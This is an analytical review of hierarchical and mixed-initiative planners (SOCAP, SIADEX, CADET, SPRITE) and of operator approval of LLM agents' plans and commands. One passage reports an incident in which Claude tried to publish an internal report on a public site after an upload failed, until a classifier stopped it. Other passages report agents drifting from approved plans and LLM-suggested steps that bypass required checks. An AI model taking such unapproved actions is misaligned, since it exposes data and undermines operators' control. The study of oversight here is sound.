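Suppose an officer wants to add the embassy's boat to the evacuation library. If the officer writes the precondition "dock free" where the rest of the library uses "dock clear", the planner will never offer the boat, and no error message will appear. If the officer forgets to record that the boat ends up at the embassy, the planner may schedule a second trip from the wrong bank. A specialist would probably catch both mistakes.

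CADET came with a point-and-click editor because its developers expected tactics to change while units were in the field. The editor let people without programming skills enter some of the required activities, potentially a majority according to Kott and colleagues. *Eliciting Planning Information from Subject Matter Experts* describes a NASA-related design that starts from documents experts already write. People who write procedures for flight controllers add planning information in the editor where they write the procedures, and the software turns the result into actions that an automated planner can use.

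### SOCAP and military deployment

SOCAP's intended users were the commander of a mission and the commander's joint staff. Its library followed the order in which the military makes these decisions:

| Level | Decision | Who normally makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type of mission, such as a show of force | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| 2 | Which threats to counter, and where | The regional commander's staff |
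| 3 | Operations, major forces and their destinations | The regional commander, then Forces Command |
| 4 | How to transport the forces | Transportation Command |

Desimone counts this match among SOCAP's successes, but it wasn't perfect. Skidmore points out that the regional commander usually specifies only the type of force, and Forces Command then picks the actual units. The library combined both decisions in one step, so an operator who picked a method at level 3 took over part of another headquarters' job.

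The operator could leave all the choices to the software, make them all personally, or do something in between, and could change this during planning. SOCAP could list the methods that would achieve each goal and the candidates that satisfied the constraints on each open value, such as which infantry brigade to send. SIPE-2 had offered similar choices, but so many that they confused anyone who wasn't an expert in the software. SRI therefore built a separate interface around the information that military planners cared about.

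SRI demonstrated SOCAP at US Central Command and the Pentagon in early 1992. The team connected SOCAP to DART, the deployment tool that Transportation Command's staff already used daily. SOCAP drafted the campaign, another program added supporting units and supplies, and DART tested whether the available transport could deliver everything on time. If the transport fell short, the operator could change a high-level decision in SOCAP instead of editing the deployment list line by line.

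The demonstration also exposed gaps in SIPE-2. The planner did not represent how long an action takes, so two operations dated day 24 and day 26 could appear in the plan with no order between them. It treated every constraint as absolute. It also planned a separate response to every enemy force, even when several small ones stood close together and one larger friendly unit could have dealt with them all. Desimone considered writing methods for the different ways of grouping enemy forces but judged this impractical for large problems. The number of possible groupings rises from 52 for five forces to 115,975 for ten.

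At that point, SRI had tested SOCAP on a single scenario from the Armed Forces Staff College. Desimone and Skidmore both expected further development, and a later paper, *SOCAP*, reports that the team connected the planner to a temporal reasoner and other tools in response to what it had learned. Skidmore concluded that the technology could speed up crisis planning, but neither Desimone's account nor Skidmore's compares planning times with and without it. Skidmore also wrote that the military had no planner in operational use that generated its own plans.

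### O-Plan and I-X

The Edinburgh group behind O-Plan applied it to the operations of small army units, and Kott and colleagues call this work very mature. Its successor, I-X, is also meant for emergency response. *Practical HTN Planning*, a set of slides on both systems, describes methods as pieces of procedural knowledge "at a human scale", such as standard operating procedures, typically with five to eight actions each.

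This size makes a method easy to read. It also lets us estimate roughly how many choices an operator who picks every method would make. If each method has six steps, applying one replaces a task with six, adding five to the plan. Expanding a single task into 200 actions, the upper end of SOCAP's plans, then takes about 40 methods. A plan of 500 actions takes about 100.

Little has been published on how people used either system. O-Plan's influence is easier to see in other people's research than in any organisation's daily work.

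### SIADEX and forest fires in Andalusia

SIADEX, from the University of Granada, drafts plans for fighting forest fires in southern Spain. In *Reducing the impact of AI Planning on end users*, Castillo, Fdez-Olivares and colleagues describe its users as the fire directors, who make the main decisions, and the technical and administrative staff who issue orders and track how they are carried out.

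Much of the information that SIADEX's planner needed changed from day to day, including the state of 32 facilities, 341 brigades, 94 pumping vehicles and 27 helicopters. The developers put this information in a shared database that staff could update through a web page. They also added the planner as a toolbar in the mapping software that technical staff already used. A fire director marks the areas of operation and the targets on the map, clicks a button, and gets a plan that the software can convert into a spreadsheet or a chart.

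MITECO's *Inventario de tecnologías disponibles en España para la lucha contra la desertificación*, a Spanish government inventory, adds that staff could choose among several proposed plans, compare a plan with their own, or practise on past fires. During a fire, the software would ask staff to confirm events as they happened and replan after a failure. In both descriptions, operators choose goals and complete plans more than individual methods.

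The methods were harder to maintain than the list of resources. The fire service's protocols existed only in training and working documents, so the developers encoded them by hand, and only a planning expert could change them afterwards. Castillo and colleagues write that they were not happy with this because it made the fire service dependent on them.

The same team had an easier time in distance learning. Course authors there already labelled their materials with standard information about order, difficulty and dependence. The software could generate the whole library from these labels and updated it whenever a teacher changed one. Castillo and colleagues conclude that a planner is much easier to introduce where an organisation already keeps its procedures in a form a computer can read. Palao Reinés, a member of the team, developed a graphical notation intended for commercial use in writing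 hierarchical planning libraries, in the doctoral thesis *Notación Gráfica para la representación de dominios de planificación jerárquica* (2010).

Andalusia's environment ministry funded SIADEX from 2003 to 2006, and the university then transferred the technology to a company the researchers had founded. It is unclear how far the fire service adopted SIADEX. In 2007, Castillo and colleagues described the planner as already part of the staff's ordinary software. The government inventory, dated December 2008, still says that staff design their plans by hand and that SIADEX "will improve" the process, though its wording may come from an older document. Neither source reports how SIADEX performed in a real fire or how its plans compared with the directors' own.

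### CADET and army battle planning

CADET's users are the planning staff of an army brigade or division. They normally start with a commander's sketch of the battle and a short written statement. Three or four officers then spend two to eight hours working out what every unit must do. They record the result in a synchronization matrix, a chart with time across the top and kinds of activity, such as manoeuvre and logistics, down the side.

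With CADET, an officer enters the outline as 2 to 20 high-level tasks, and the program expands it into as many as 500 actions in about 20 seconds. It also predicts enemy actions and plans responses to them. If one unit has to pass through another's lines, for example, CADET assumes that enemy artillery within range will fire on them and adds tasks to locate and attack that artillery. It doesn't predict how the enemy will respond to those tasks, because the developers found that this added detail without making the plan more useful. The officer then spends 5 to 30 minutes changing the outline or the detailed plan.

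CADET's developers chose to put little emphasis on step-by-step cooperation because it takes time and they thought researchers still understood it poorly. The officer decides the overall scheme of the battle, but CADET has only one procedure for breaking down each kind of activity, which selects steps to suit the situation. The officer therefore never sees a list of alternative methods like HICAP's.

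Officers could stop the program after every ten or so new tasks and make changes. They typically did so only a few times, until they were confident in the program, and then let it run to the end. Their trust may have been justified, or they may have been accepting finished plans uncritically, a risk raised by the flight-planning experiments. Kott and colleagues didn't test whether these officers would have noticed a bad plan.

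The program almost never backtracks. If constraints conflict, it completes the plan anyway and highlights the violations. The developers chose this because officers could often resolve a conflict with knowledge the program lacked, or decide the risk was worth taking. MAPGEN, by contrast, always kept the plan consistent, which its operators sometimes found too strict.

### A blind comparison with human staff

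Kott and colleagues compared CADET's plans with those of human staff, using five scenarios of brigade offensives from recent army exercises. For each scenario, they had the original outline and the matrix that the exercise staff had written by hand. They ran CADET on the same outlines without adapting its library, and a retired officer changed or deleted no more than 2–3% of CADET's entries.

To hide where the plans came from, the team prepared each one in two styles, making 20 packages. One style looked like human work, with spelling errors and inconsistent abbreviations, while the other used uniform terms, like a computer's output. Nine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels on active duty, graded four packages each without knowing how the plans were made. No officer saw the same scenario twice. They graded on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 was the typical quality of army plans.

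| | Human staff | CADET with an editor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Person-hours per plan | About 16 | About 0.4 |

The difference in grades was not statistically significant, and Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET worked much faster without loss of quality. The experiment was too small to support the claim about quality. The nine judges gave 36 gradings, so each side had about 18. With a standard deviation of 2.0, the standard error of the difference is

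√(2.0²/18 + 2.0²/18) ≈ 0.67

An approximate 95% interval for the difference is then −0.2 ± 1.3, so CADET's plans could be about 1.5 points worse than the human ones or about 1.1 points better.

The style of the plans also seems to have affected the grades. Kott and colleagues report a mean of 3.9 for the human plans in their original style and 4.4 for CADET's plans in theirs. If the two styles count equally towards the overall means, the other two figures follow:

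| Look of the plan | Human staff | CADET with an editor |
|---|---|---|
| Human style | 3.9 | About 4.0 |
| Machine style | About 4.9 | 4.4 |

Tidying up the human plans raised their grade by about a point, five times the overall gap between the staff's grades and CADET's. Kott and colleagues note that CADET scored higher when each plan kept its own style, but neat presentation could explain that. Among the tidy plans, the human ones scored higher. With so few gradings, any of these differences could be due to chance.

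The evidence on time is stronger, though the 16 hours are an estimate. Nobody had recorded how long the exercise staffs worked, so the team asked people who had taken part in or observed similar exercises. The 0.4 hours exclude the time needed to enter the outline, because the developers expected it to arrive in digital form. Even if an officer had needed an hour to enter it, CADET would still have been about 11 times faster.

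In a second trial at Fort Leavenworth, two teams of eight officers went through a full cycle of brigade planning, one working by hand and the other using CADET with other software. The team with software finished much faster and produced plans of comparable quality. Kott and colleagues see no sign that the software encouraged planning by the book, but with only one team using each method, the result may reflect the officers as much as the tools.

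The matrix was a problem in both settings. Some judges disliked CADET's long, detailed matrices, apparently because they assumed that staff officers had wasted hours on them. Users also had trouble reading them, even though the army had used the format for years. Kott and colleagues suggest that a matrix works as shorthand for one's own thinking but not for presenting someone else's.

Army laboratories connected CADET to other experimental software, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in a programme called Command Post of the Future. CADET remained a prototype. Wikipedia's draft article *Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool (CADET)* credits it with influencing RAID, a later DARPA programme that produced technology the Army and Marine Corps adopted.

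### Why few of these planners reached daily use

In the preface to their *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (2005), Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan write that few successful mixed-initiative systems had been fielded. They list five challenges: finding the parts of a task where the system helps most, making the software fast while keeping its plans feasible and good, communicating ideas between person and computer, winning users' acceptance, and measuring the effect on planning as a whole. Developers' own accounts also mention the cost of libraries and the end of research funding, which are not on the list. In the workshop's opening paper, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens add that most evaluations tried to show that these systems can help, not when or by how much.

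The effort of maintaining method libraries is a more convincing explanation for the limited use of these planners than the effort of building them, though the latter is a common explanation. Georgievski and Aiello (2015) call hierarchical planning controversial because it depends on so much well-structured knowledge. But SOCAP, SIADEX and CADET all had working libraries by the time their developers tried to interest users, so the initial effort did not stop them. Skidmore writes that each new scenario required a lot of additional knowledge in SOCAP, and Andalusia's fire service could not change its own protocols in SIADEX. An organisation that adopts such a planner also needs permanent access to specialists.

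Another explanation is that planners took control away from their users. Skidmore gives this as one reason the military had no generative planners in operation, along with complexity and lack of speed. SRI made the same argument for PASSAT. This is probably true of fully automatic planners, but it can't explain what happened to SOCAP, whose operators could make every choice themselves. CADET's users could intervene at every stage but mostly stopped doing so. Control seems to matter most to people who have to defend the plan, like MAPGEN's operators.

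How well a planner fit existing work explains more of the record. Transportation Command's staff took up DART, which worked on the deployment lists they already produced. MAPGEN, the clearest success among the mixed-initiative planners, kept an interface that mission staff already knew and supplied a plan the mission needed every day. SOCAP had no place in anyone's routine, because the regional commanders' staffs still built their plans by hand. However, a good fit wasn't enough for SIADEX, which ran inside software that the fire service used daily, or for CADET, which produced the army's own kind of chart.

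Funding also played a part. Research agencies and laboratories paid for most of these systems, usually under contracts that ended with a demonstration or a prototype. One example is the planner in *A Hybrid Architecture for Real-Time Mixed-Initiative Planning and Control* (Mitchell, 1997), which combined past cases with hierarchical planning to help a ship's crew respond to threats, as part of a DARPA programme on ship automation. HICAP never got a place in a military exercise. But funding can end because a system found no users, so the loss of funding may be as much a result of the other problems as a cause.

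Upkeep and fit with existing work are therefore the most likely obstacles, and they make each other worse. A staff that uses a planner every day has a reason to keep its library up to date, but one that opens it only in a crisis will probably find the library out of date. This judgement rests on a handful of cases, and almost all the evidence comes from developers, who know more about their software than about the organisations that declined it.

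### Templates in planning tools today

Ten years after the workshop, Smith, Sprinkle and colleagues (2015), in *"Fixing" the Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, still described the army's planning process as deliberate, time-consuming and manual. *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning* (2025) reports that the Pentagon has introduced AI tools at general staff level, but that automation remains difficult at lower levels. In 2024, the US government asked small businesses for ways to automate work on courses of action, the military's term for candidate plans. The request came under the same small-business programme that CADET had started under in 1996.

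The current project most similar to the method libraries is the Navy-funded SPRITE. Karen Myers, who led much of the earlier research on advice and sketches, is one of its developers. According to Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2023), *SPRITE*, planners usually record their plans afterwards in PowerPoint, Excel or Word, where other software can't analyse them. A newer program, the Advanced Multi-echelon Planning Tool (AMPT), stores plans as structured data, but entering them takes a long time. SPRITE adds reusable templates to AMPT and learns them from existing plans, so nobody has to write them from scratch.

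It turns part of an old plan into a template as follows:

1. It replaces specific ships, places and times with variables. If the same ship appears twice in the old plan, both places get the same variable.
2. It keeps the type of each resource, along with the relative times and positions of the events.
3. It looks for relationships. If the old plan used an aircraft carrier, a destroyer squadron and an air wing from one carrier strike group, an operator who names another group gets that group's carrier, squadron and air wing.
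4. It looks for repetition. If every ship in a squadron had to refuel, the template repeats the task for each ship in whichever squadron the operator names.

The operator can browse the templates, fill one in, and change its times or resources.

This avoids much of the work of writing methods, but the templates contain less knowledge. SPRITE records the interval between two events but not the reason for it. A template learned from an evacuation of 30 people, with 20 minutes for the weapons inspection, would also allow 20 minutes for the 90 people in the hotel. Gervasio and colleagues acknowledge that preconditions, effects and other background knowledge often determine the timing. An operator therefore has to judge whether a template suits the situation, much as HICAP's users did with recorded episodes.

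In a trial of SPRITE, nine people each built a simple and a complex plan, both by hand and with templates. Templates significantly reduced the time and the number of mouse clicks, and every error occurred in a plan built by hand. Because the participants were relative novices, the researchers gave them the full specification of each plan to enter. The trial therefore shows that templates speed up data entry, but not that people choose suitable templates or make better plans with them.

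As of November 2023, the team planned to run classified trials with fleet operators during the 2024 fiscal year and was exploring how to move the ideas into the Navy's Maritime Tactical Command and Control system. It had also drawn on experience with Command Post of the Future, the programme that had once used CADET. The programme's software for sharing and displaying information became a widely used army system, and users could automate repetitive tasks by demonstrating them.

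Emergency services seem to be further behind. During SPRITE's development, potential users said templates would suit firefighting and medical work, among other tasks. But one of the best-documented hierarchical planners for an emergency service is still SIADEX, a project of the 2000s.

Newer planning tools based on generative AI also depend on prepared knowledge. Breaking Defense (2026) reports on a US Air Force trial in which the tools received the commander's general guidance and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, including the probability that each would defeat a given target. The developers of one tool first made sure it could process the briefing material, and its proposals were 97 percent "viable and tactically valid". A staff that uses such a tool doesn't have to write methods, but it must still keep the spreadsheets correct and up to date.

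## Choosing and vetoing steps when a language model writes the plan

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can propose a way to do almost any task, even if nobody has written methods for it. When connected to tools that let it run code, open web pages or send messages, it becomes an agent that can also carry out the proposal. Many agents show the operator a plan and wait for approval before starting. Like HICAP and PASSAT, they give the operator a say in how the software pursues a goal, but nobody has to build a library of methods first. In those earlier systems, however, the library and the constraint checks also gave an approved plan a definite meaning, and most agents have no equivalent.

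### From request to action

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, is a well-documented example. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a lead model, the Orchestrator, which directs helper agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. A task goes through these steps:

1. The operator types a request. If it is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question.
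2. The Orchestrator writes a plan as a list of steps. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the helper that will do it.
3. The operator rewrites steps on the screen, describes a change in a message, or asks for a new plan. The Orchestrator then produces an updated version, and this repeats until the operator accepts one.
4. The Orchestrator works through the accepted plan. In each round it reviews the progress so far and writes an instruction for one helper.
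5. If the plan no longer seems workable, the Orchestrator writes a new one and asks the operator to approve it.

Individual actions go through a separate check. Scrolling a page goes ahead automatically, while uploading a file always needs the operator's approval because nobody can undo it. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, another language model determines whether the operator must approve them. The operator can also pause the agent at any time and take over its browser.

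Suppose a travel office asks such an agent to get ninety hotel guests to a reception at the embassy across the river. The agent might plan to find a company with two fifty-seat buses, book them for two o'clock and email the guests. An operator who knows the bridge is closed can change the first step to "find a boat", and the agent will look for one. These plans are much shorter than a military staff's. On three of the four benchmarks Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps.

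*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He and Zhang, 2026) classifies edits to such a plan by whether the operator describes the change in words or alters the structure directly, whether the edit applies to the whole plan or a chosen part, and whether it concerns high-level or low-level steps. "Keep everyone off the bridge" is a worded edit to the whole plan, much like Myers's advice, while deleting one step is a structural edit to a part. In a user study of the paper's prototype, AMBIPOM, people mixed worded and structural edits and traded effort against control and risk.

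### What the library used to settle

No method in the hotel library used a boat, so the planner could not suggest one. A language model isn't limited to a library, so it can suggest the boat itself or accept it from the operator. But nobody can list the remaining options or establish that there are none. When a hierarchical planner has searched a finite library without success, the operator knows that the goal, the constraints or the library must change. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues point out that language models sometimes produce plans even for problems that have no solution.

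Most agents also lack a domain model, a formal description of actions and their conditions that lets a planner test whether steps fit together. The convoy's constraint network, for example, rejected a 70-minute inspection because it left too little time for the drive. In Magentic-UI, the same plan would be two steps in ordinary English, and no part of the planning loop is designed to add up the times. A capable model will often catch a clash this simple, but the operator can't tell from the plan whether anything checked the times.

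The agent may also not follow the approved plan. When the Mars rover staff approved a plan, other staff turned its activities into commands. An agent instead generates each action as it goes, with the plan as part of the text it works from. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent, covering four language models and eight variations of the plan. Without an explicit plan, the agents fell back on workflows from their training, which were often incomplete. The standard plan helped them fix more software problems, and repeating it periodically reduced violations, which suggests that agents otherwise drift away from it. Agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

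An agent can therefore complete a task while ignoring the way the operator chose. This hardly matters if the operator cares only about the result, but it matters a great deal to an officer who picks the convoy because of anti-aircraft missiles. Tests that measure only task success do not detect this. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports measures of the process as well as task success, for agents working in simulated households, on websites and on software.

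### Six errands and 248 people

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on approving and editing agents' plans. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time, planned six everyday errands and carried them out in a simulation, turning each main step of a plan into exactly one action. The study split 248 people into four groups by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the agent's actions during execution. The table shows the percentage of correct results.

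| Errand | Neither | Correct actions only | Edit plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Television repair booking | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Change to a weekly alarm | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Return flight | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

The averages don't differ significantly, but the results for some individual errands do. In the currency errand, the agent's plan put both exchanges into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. The tutorial had explained that each step could hold only one action, and the editing screen had a button for splitting a step. Even so, only about one in eight or ten people who could edit the plan ended up with the right result.

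Editing often made good plans worse. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5. In the groups that could edit plans, the three that started at 5 fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 on average, and the flawed currency plan rose only from 2.0 to about 2.4. Participants used the editing buttons most often to delete steps, with 394 deletions against 183 additions and 126 splits. Some participants complained that the plans were too detailed. They may have deleted details that looked unnecessary but the agent needed to fill in an action.

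People also trusted the agent's plans for the first three errands, though all three plans were flawed. Depending on the errand, 79% to 97% of participants who couldn't edit the plan said they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were tidy and covered most of the request.

In the Japan errand the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its actions caught this more often, though more than three quarters of them still got a wrong result. He et al. conclude that involvement during execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning. That conclusion rests mainly on this errand, because correcting actions made no significant difference to the results of the other five.

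Even a perfect plan led to the wrong result about a third of the time, usually because the agent entered a wrong value or failed to produce a valid action. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The findings about people are less likely to be out of date, since better models write even more convincing plans. Participants with more control reported a heavier workload and less confidence.

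### Plans that people wanted to change

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Many edited the plans before execution, usually to add a preference. Four said the agent followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it had not incorporated their changes. Several found it excessive to ask for a change and then have to approve the changed plan. One noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website, and decided to trust it anyway.

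The team also measured the effect of help on 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general research tasks, with a second language model playing the user. When this simulated user had notes that included a human-written solution plan, the share of correct answers rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The agent asked the simulated user for help in only 10% of tasks. Mozannar and colleagues consider the gain a lower bound on what real people could contribute, because real people can step in whenever they like.

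The simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had none, so the gain overstates the effect of steering by an unknown amount. Real operators seldom know the solution already, and the people in the errand study often approved flawed plans. Still, the result suggests that an agent can use good guidance when it gets some.

### What users of a coding agent approve

Developers have much larger samples. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of its plans.

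Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate could be sensible. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, with a refusal rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, a model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced approval requests with the classifier as the default for most individual and team users.

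The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt less. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if people stop reading. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still misses 11%.

The 39% is harder to interpret. A user may reject a plan because it is wrong, or because rejecting it is the easiest way to ask for a small change. Still, users don't just approve plans automatically. They also see plans less often than commands, and a plan describes the work in terms the user chose to think about.

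Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Some of the rise probably occurs because users who are no longer asked to approve commands can't refuse them and have to interrupt instead.

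The same analysis covers 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 turns that the agent ended itself. Claude sorted the reasons, so the categories are approximate:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
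| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements changed | 5% |

So the agent most often stops to let the user choose a method, as HICAP's operators did. Otherwise the division of labour is nearly the reverse of HICAP's, where doctrine fixed the tasks and the operator chose how to do them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, finds that people typically make most decisions about what to do, and the agent makes most decisions about how to do it.

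### A planner that asks a language model for methods

One way to regain some of the old guarantees is to keep the hierarchical planner and use the language model only for the gaps in its library, as ChatHTN does. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues explain the process with a package that has to travel by truck, plane and truck:

1. The planner applies its method for transporting a package, which gives three subtasks, one for each leg.
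2. It breaks the first truck leg into loading, driving and unloading, and simulates each action to update its record of the world.
3. It finds no method for the plane leg. It sends ChatGPT the task with its preconditions and effects, the current state and the definitions of all available actions, and asks for a breakdown.
4. In a second query, it asks ChatGPT to restate the answer using only the names of those actions.
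5. It adds these actions to its list of tasks, followed by a verifier. This is a dummy action that changes nothing and whose preconditions are the effects that the plane leg should have, here that the package is at the second airport.
6. It simulates the actions in order. If one of them can't be carried out, or the verifier's preconditions don't hold, the attempt fails. Otherwise the planner goes on to the last truck leg with its own methods.

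These checks make ChatHTN sound: any plan it returns achieves the declared effects of its tasks, as long as the actions work as the domain model describes. It is not complete, so it may fail on a problem that has a solution. The team found that ChatGPT's suggestions could make the planner loop, so they had it abandon an attempt whenever the same task came up again in the same state.

The check covers what a task achieves but not how. In the hotel evacuation, the declared effect of "board the evacuees" might be that everyone is on the buses. The weapons inspection is a subtask of the boarding method and may not be listed in the effects. If that method were missing, ChatGPT could suggest seating everyone immediately, with no inspection, and the plan would still pass.

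A subtler problem is that ChatHTN also calls ChatGPT when the library has methods for a task but all of them have failed. The road convoy requires a free escort unit. If the library's author attached this condition to the method and not to the action of driving, ChatGPT can suggest that the buses drive without an escort when none is available. The verifier accepts the plan because all ninety civilians reach the embassy. An ordinary hierarchical planner would have reported that it had no plan, as the author intended.

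Authors can prevent a suggestion from skipping a required step, such as an inspection, by attaching the rule to the actions or adding it to the declared effects. For example, they could let the buses leave only if every passenger has been through the inspection. An operator could also review each suggestion before the planner adds it, but ChatHTN doesn't have this step. Review would matter more in the later version by Xu and Muñoz-Avila, which turns suggestions into permanent methods. That version sometimes solves more problems than the original, but it could also reuse a suggestion that skips the inspection in later plans.

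A language model can also write heuristics, the rules of thumb a hierarchical planner uses to decide which options to explore first, as in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026). A bad heuristic can waste time or lead to a clumsy plan, but the model does less damage here because every plan still has to come from the library's methods.

### Machine-written courses of action

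In a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), the US Air Force has tested software that proposes courses of action. Air University's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that in the 2025 round, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, and was about as accurate as they were. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

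Breaking Defense (2025) reports that some of the plans from this round would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said that for the foreseeable future a person would have to check whether plans are viable. That is difficult because two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute each, checking the options for one problem would take five hours, and if 70% were valid, about 90 would be unusable.

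The next round, DASH-3, the source of the 97% figure mentioned earlier, had seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force, according to ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026). Canada and the United Kingdom also took part. The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives these results:

| | Time per course of action | Viable and tactically valid |
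|---|---|---|
| Human planners | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Software | Under a minute | 97% for the best tool |

Breaking Defense adds that the officer in charge reported no hallucinations, or invented facts. The gap is striking, but it is between the best tool and typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* also notes that Air Force training doesn't normally cover the scenario, which may explain why barely half of the human plans were valid. It also matters whether the judges knew which plans came from software. In CADET's blind comparison, neat presentation appeared to raise the grades of human plans by about a point out of ten.

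An operator needs to know how often a person who chooses among the software's proposals ends up with a good one, and neither percentage measures that. If the best tool is right 97% of the time, the person will see very few bad plans, and the example of the Claude Code testers suggests that people easily miss a rare bad item in a long series of good ones.

### Older lessons and the case against them

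**An agent should ask the operator about the approach before the details.** In a hierarchical planner, choosing between the convoy and the helicopters settles most of what follows. Claude Code's users also push back on plans far more than on commands, and the agent's most common reason for stopping is to offer them a choice of approach. But an agent's approach settles less than a hierarchical planner's method does. "Clean up the old files" looks harmless in a plan, but the command that deletes them can be dangerous. That isn't a good reason to go back to having people approve every command, since 86% of the testers let the dangerous one through. Software has to do most of the command checking, which leaves the operator free to look at the approach.

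**Showing more than one kind of plan** was one remedy proposed after the airline pilots' experiment. People in the errand study trusted flawed plans, which is a reason to try it with agents. But alternatives from one language model may all share a mistake, such as assuming that the bridge is open. The results with 300 options per problem suggest that asking for more alternatives doesn't help much. Having operators form their own view first may work better, but neither the errand study nor the Magentic-UI sessions tested either remedy.

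**A veto should apply to the outcome, and something other than the planning model should enforce it.** An agent that cannot take one route will look for another, so banning a single step is even less effective here than in a planner with a fixed library. In one of the internal incidents that Anthropic described in 2026, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, until the classifier blocked it. A hierarchical planner can track whether soldiers have been on the bridge, but most outcomes in an agent's world have no such record, so a second language model has to judge, and it will sometimes be wrong. Some bans don't need judgement. Magentic-UI, for example, can limit its browser to a list of approved websites and require the operator's permission to visit any others.

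**Deadlines, budgets and capacities are worth checking with ordinary software.** These checks need few facts, and a violation can be explained in a line or two. The best argument against this is that users of older planners struggled to keep formal models up to date. ChatHTN can do without some methods, but it still needs a complete description of every action, which nobody is likely to write for an agent that books travel or moves files. Checking total time and cost is much less work, but it can't detect that a step is impossible or missing.

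**People who must answer for a plan should be able to build it in stages.** MAPGEN's operators worked this way partly because they had to defend the plan at the approval meeting. One participant in the errand study similarly wanted to plan, test, observe, and then return to planning. Many users of agents want the opposite. A participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose", and the median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. In the errand study, control over both stages increased the workload without significantly increasing correct results. Building in stages is therefore worthwhile mainly when the operator has to explain the plan to someone else or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

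Methods that have worked are worth keeping. Magentic-UI can turn a finished task into a saved plan, which the operator can edit and reuse, and over time these plans form a small method library. But a saved plan has no preconditions, so nothing warns the operator when it no longer fits, and Hirzel and Jabbarvand found that a poor plan was worse than none. HICAP's developers dealt with the same problem in recorded episodes by storing each episode's conditions as questions. A saved plan for the hotel guests could also include such questions, starting with whether the bridge is open.
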